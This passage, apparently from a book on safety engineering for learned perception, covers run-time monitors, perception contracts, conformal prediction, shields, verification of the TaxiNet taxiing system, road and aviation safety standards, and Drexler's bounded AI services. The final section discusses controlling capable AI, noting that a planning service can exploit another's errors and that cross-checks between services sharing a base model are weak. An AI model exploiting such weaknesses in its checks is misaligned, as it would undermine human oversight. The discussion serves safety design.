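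The monitor has to intervene at the kerb, because stopping in the middle of a road is unsafe. Crossing seven metres takes the robot 4.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 65 metres. The monitor should let the robot start only if nothing is approaching within that distance. With sensors that reach 90 metres, this works for cars at up to about 69 km/h. If traffic is faster, the robot has to cross somewhere else.

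The engineers can check all this arithmetic without inspecting the neural network. But the monitor still depends on its own perception, and if its distance sensor can't detect glass, the monitor will let the robot drive into a pane. The fallback can also be the wrong action, as pulling over was in the Cruise collision.

### Contracts for perception

The monitor in the example needed to know that its distance sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. A perception contract is a requirement of this kind. It gives, for every true state $x$, the set $M(x)$ of estimates that the rest of the system can tolerate. Let $R$ be the set of safe states in which the controller is supposed to keep the system. The module $h$ produces an estimate from the state and the environment $e$, such as the weather, the controller $g$ turns the estimate into an action, and $f$ gives the next state. The contract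 has to meet two conditions:

$$\text{Conformance:}\quad h(x, e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in R \text{ and all } e \text{ covered}$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R \quad \text{for all } x \in R \text{ and all } y \in M(x)$$

In the one-variable example from the section on feedback loops, the next deviation is $-3$ times the error in the estimate. If the system is safe while the deviation stays within 0.3, the contract can allow any error up to 0.1. The proof of correctness then takes one line and doesn't involve a neural network. Engineers can also work backwards like this for real systems. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of camera-guided landing, cites earlier work that derives the weakest sufficient assumptions about a learned part from the requirements on the whole system.

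Conformance is the harder condition because the network must satisfy it in every environment covered. In practice engineers check it on data, so the proof of safety is only as reliable as a statistical test. The contract still helps because it specifies which errors to test for.

At run time the robot has the estimate but not the true state, so it must apply the contract in reverse, going from the estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, trained a network to output this set. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the set. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 33 metres, the controller uses 22.

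They tested this on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, in various kinds of weather. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction kept 33 of these (73 per cent) safe and made the journeys only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the other 12, conformance failed because the learned set did not always contain the true state. Experts had to specify in advance which environmental conditions mattered, and the method gives no guarantees for conditions they left out.

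In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) applied the same idea to a real quadcopter by learning such a set for its vision system. Using this set, the quadcopter landed safely on its pad, whereas a baseline controller that ignored the possible error failed.

### Conformal prediction

Miao and colleagues' learned set comes without a proof of how often it contains the true state. Conformal prediction supplies one for any module, however opaque. For a module that estimates distances, the procedure is short:

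1. Collect $n$ new examples with known distances, and record how far off the module is on each.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and call it $\hat{q}$.
4. In use, report every distance within $\hat{q}$ of the module's estimate.

With 999 examples and $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, $\hat{q}$ is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres and the module estimates that a car is 20 metres away, the reported range is 19.2 to 20.8 metres. The range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

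The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the 990 smallest 99 per cent of the time. Exchangeability holds for independent draws from the same distribution, but it fails when the calibration images come from summer and the module is then used for winter driving.

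Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average, like calibration, so the ranges can miss the truth much more often in fog than they do overall. Like testing, the method also needs many examples to support a low failure rate. A finite range at failure rate $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples, which is 999 for a rate of one in 1,000 and almost a billion for one in a billion.

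*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combined conformal prediction with a monitor called a shield. A simulated wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. The perception network sorted each camera image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and the conformal version returned a set of these combinations. The shield allowed an action only if it was safe for every combination in the set.

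Raising the guaranteed coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also made the sets larger, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was safe for every possibility in the set. At 95 per cent coverage, it completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that used only the network's best guess, but at 99 and 99.5 per cent it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. These figures may understate the value of the stricter settings, because an aircraft that stops on a taxiway and calls for help has avoided a crash.

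Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the overall risk only for a robot that perceives perfectly. Even then it guarantees little, since with the strictest shield they tested it allows a risk of up to 96 per cent after 30 steps. The bound is hard to extend to real perception because the shield changes where the robot goes, so the calibration images are no longer exchangeable with the images it sees. They suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

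### Proving that a camera-guided aircraft stays on the runway

A proof about the whole feedback loop would avoid the problem of adding up risks from step to step. The standard test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), its network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. A simple formula then turns these estimates into a steering angle.

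Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved two properties of such a system on a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. The aircraft stays on the runway, and within a few seconds it gets close to the centre. The proof works as follows:

1. Train a generator, a network that turns a position, a heading and two extra numbers into a runway image. The extra numbers stand for differences such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
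2. Connect the generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs, whereas an image has 128 pixels even after shrinking.
3. Divide all positions and headings into small cells, and calculate the full range of steering angles possible in each cell.
4. Work out which cells the aircraft could reach next from each cell, and check that no chain of cells leads off the runway.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce, and the generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the steps that made the problem manageable, including shrinking colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in grey and replacing the original generator with a smaller one. Katz and colleagues measured how close the generator could come to each training image.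 This check is useful, but it doesn't cover snow or another aircraft on the runway.

Other tests show how much the aircraft's performance depends on the images. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft five metres off the centreline. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within one metre of the centreline even 90 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof did not cover the noisy images and staying on the runway is a much weaker requirement. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's requirement as staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

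The newest results come from a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the best earlier method left 38 per cent of the starting states undecided, while theirs decided all of them using the same generator. For a version with colour images, which nobody had verified before, their method decided more than 80 per cent. "Decided" includes states from which the car provably fails, so these figures don't measure how safe the car is.

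For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator's arbitrary extra numbers with physical quantities such as the lighting. Unlike with the older generators, engineers can therefore say which conditions a proof covers. The proof still applies to the real car only to the extent that the generated images are faithful. Predicted failures are easier to confirm than proofs, because engineers can reproduce them on a test track.

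Most guarantees of this kind cover small problems. *VISION-SLS* (2026) observes that methods with guarantees mainly handle simple, linear systems or rely on the separation principle, whose assumptions a street robot doesn't meet. The learning methods that scale to complicated visual tasks produce controllers that are hard to certify.

### What safety standards ask for

Road-safety standards mostly require a documented argument, not a proof. ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions. Its numerical targets for random hardware faults, as low as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, don't apply to a network that runs as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that kind of error. Developers must find the conditions that trigger such errors, such as low sun, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also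 look for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet, and argue that few remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned part from the vehicle's, justify their choice of data, analyse the causes of errors and keep monitoring the system after release. None of these standards specifies how often a perception module may miss a pedestrian.

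Aviation regulators require that a failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it. They don't ask developers to demonstrate this rate for software by testing, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers instead trace every line of critical code to a requirement and test it thoroughly. This method works badly for a neural network because its millions of parameters don't correspond to individual requirements.

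The European regulator EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and give evidence that the network's performance will carry over to new data within them. They also monitor whether the system has left those conditions. These steps are reasonable, but each depends on describing the conditions correctly. The guidance doesn't cover systems that act without human supervision, where a correct description would matter most.

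### Drexler's bounded services

All these safeguards need a boundary where engineers can check something, such as an estimate, a set of states or a proposed action. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people should build even the most capable AI out of parts with such boundaries. He describes a world of AI services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a component. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can become as capable as a general superintelligence without being a single agent with goals of its own.

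Drexler's view of opaque parts is close to the position Yudkowsky took on Google's vision module in 2013. People may never understand how a learned component works inside, but they can control what information and resources it receives and what its output is used for. They can also have competing services check one another. Drexler writes that services reduce the problem of controlling general agents without solving it, and that they could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

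A version of the argument came up at the 2013 meeting. Karnofsky had proposed an AI that, like Google Maps, only suggests plans that people are free to ignore. Amodei thought a defender of such tools could argue that their parts would arrive early and people could test them as much as they liked. Yudkowsky objected that people would follow the suggestions without really understanding them.

For perception, Drexler's advice is good. If a delivery robot's perception is a separate service, engineers can give that service a contract, monitor it and test it on its own. A single network that turns images into movements has no state estimate for a contract to cover. But limiting a component's task doesn't limit its consequences. In the Uber crash, every part of the software had a narrow job, and much of the harm came from how the parts fitted together. A robot built from services is also still goal-directed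 if one of them plans, and that service's search can exploit errors in another.

Checks between services are also weaker than they look if a dozen companies build their services on the same base model, because the errors then have a common cause.

The other doubt is whether developers will want to build AI this way. Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value over a collection of services. But the writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that an AI that acts for itself is more useful than one that waits for instructions, and that it learns faster because it can choose its own data. By 2026 the leading companies were selling general models that work as agents for hours at a time. Customers mostly give these models limited tasks, as Drexler would expect. But a single network typically reads the screen, makes the plan and clicks the button, so limiting the task doesn't separate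 perception from planning and action.
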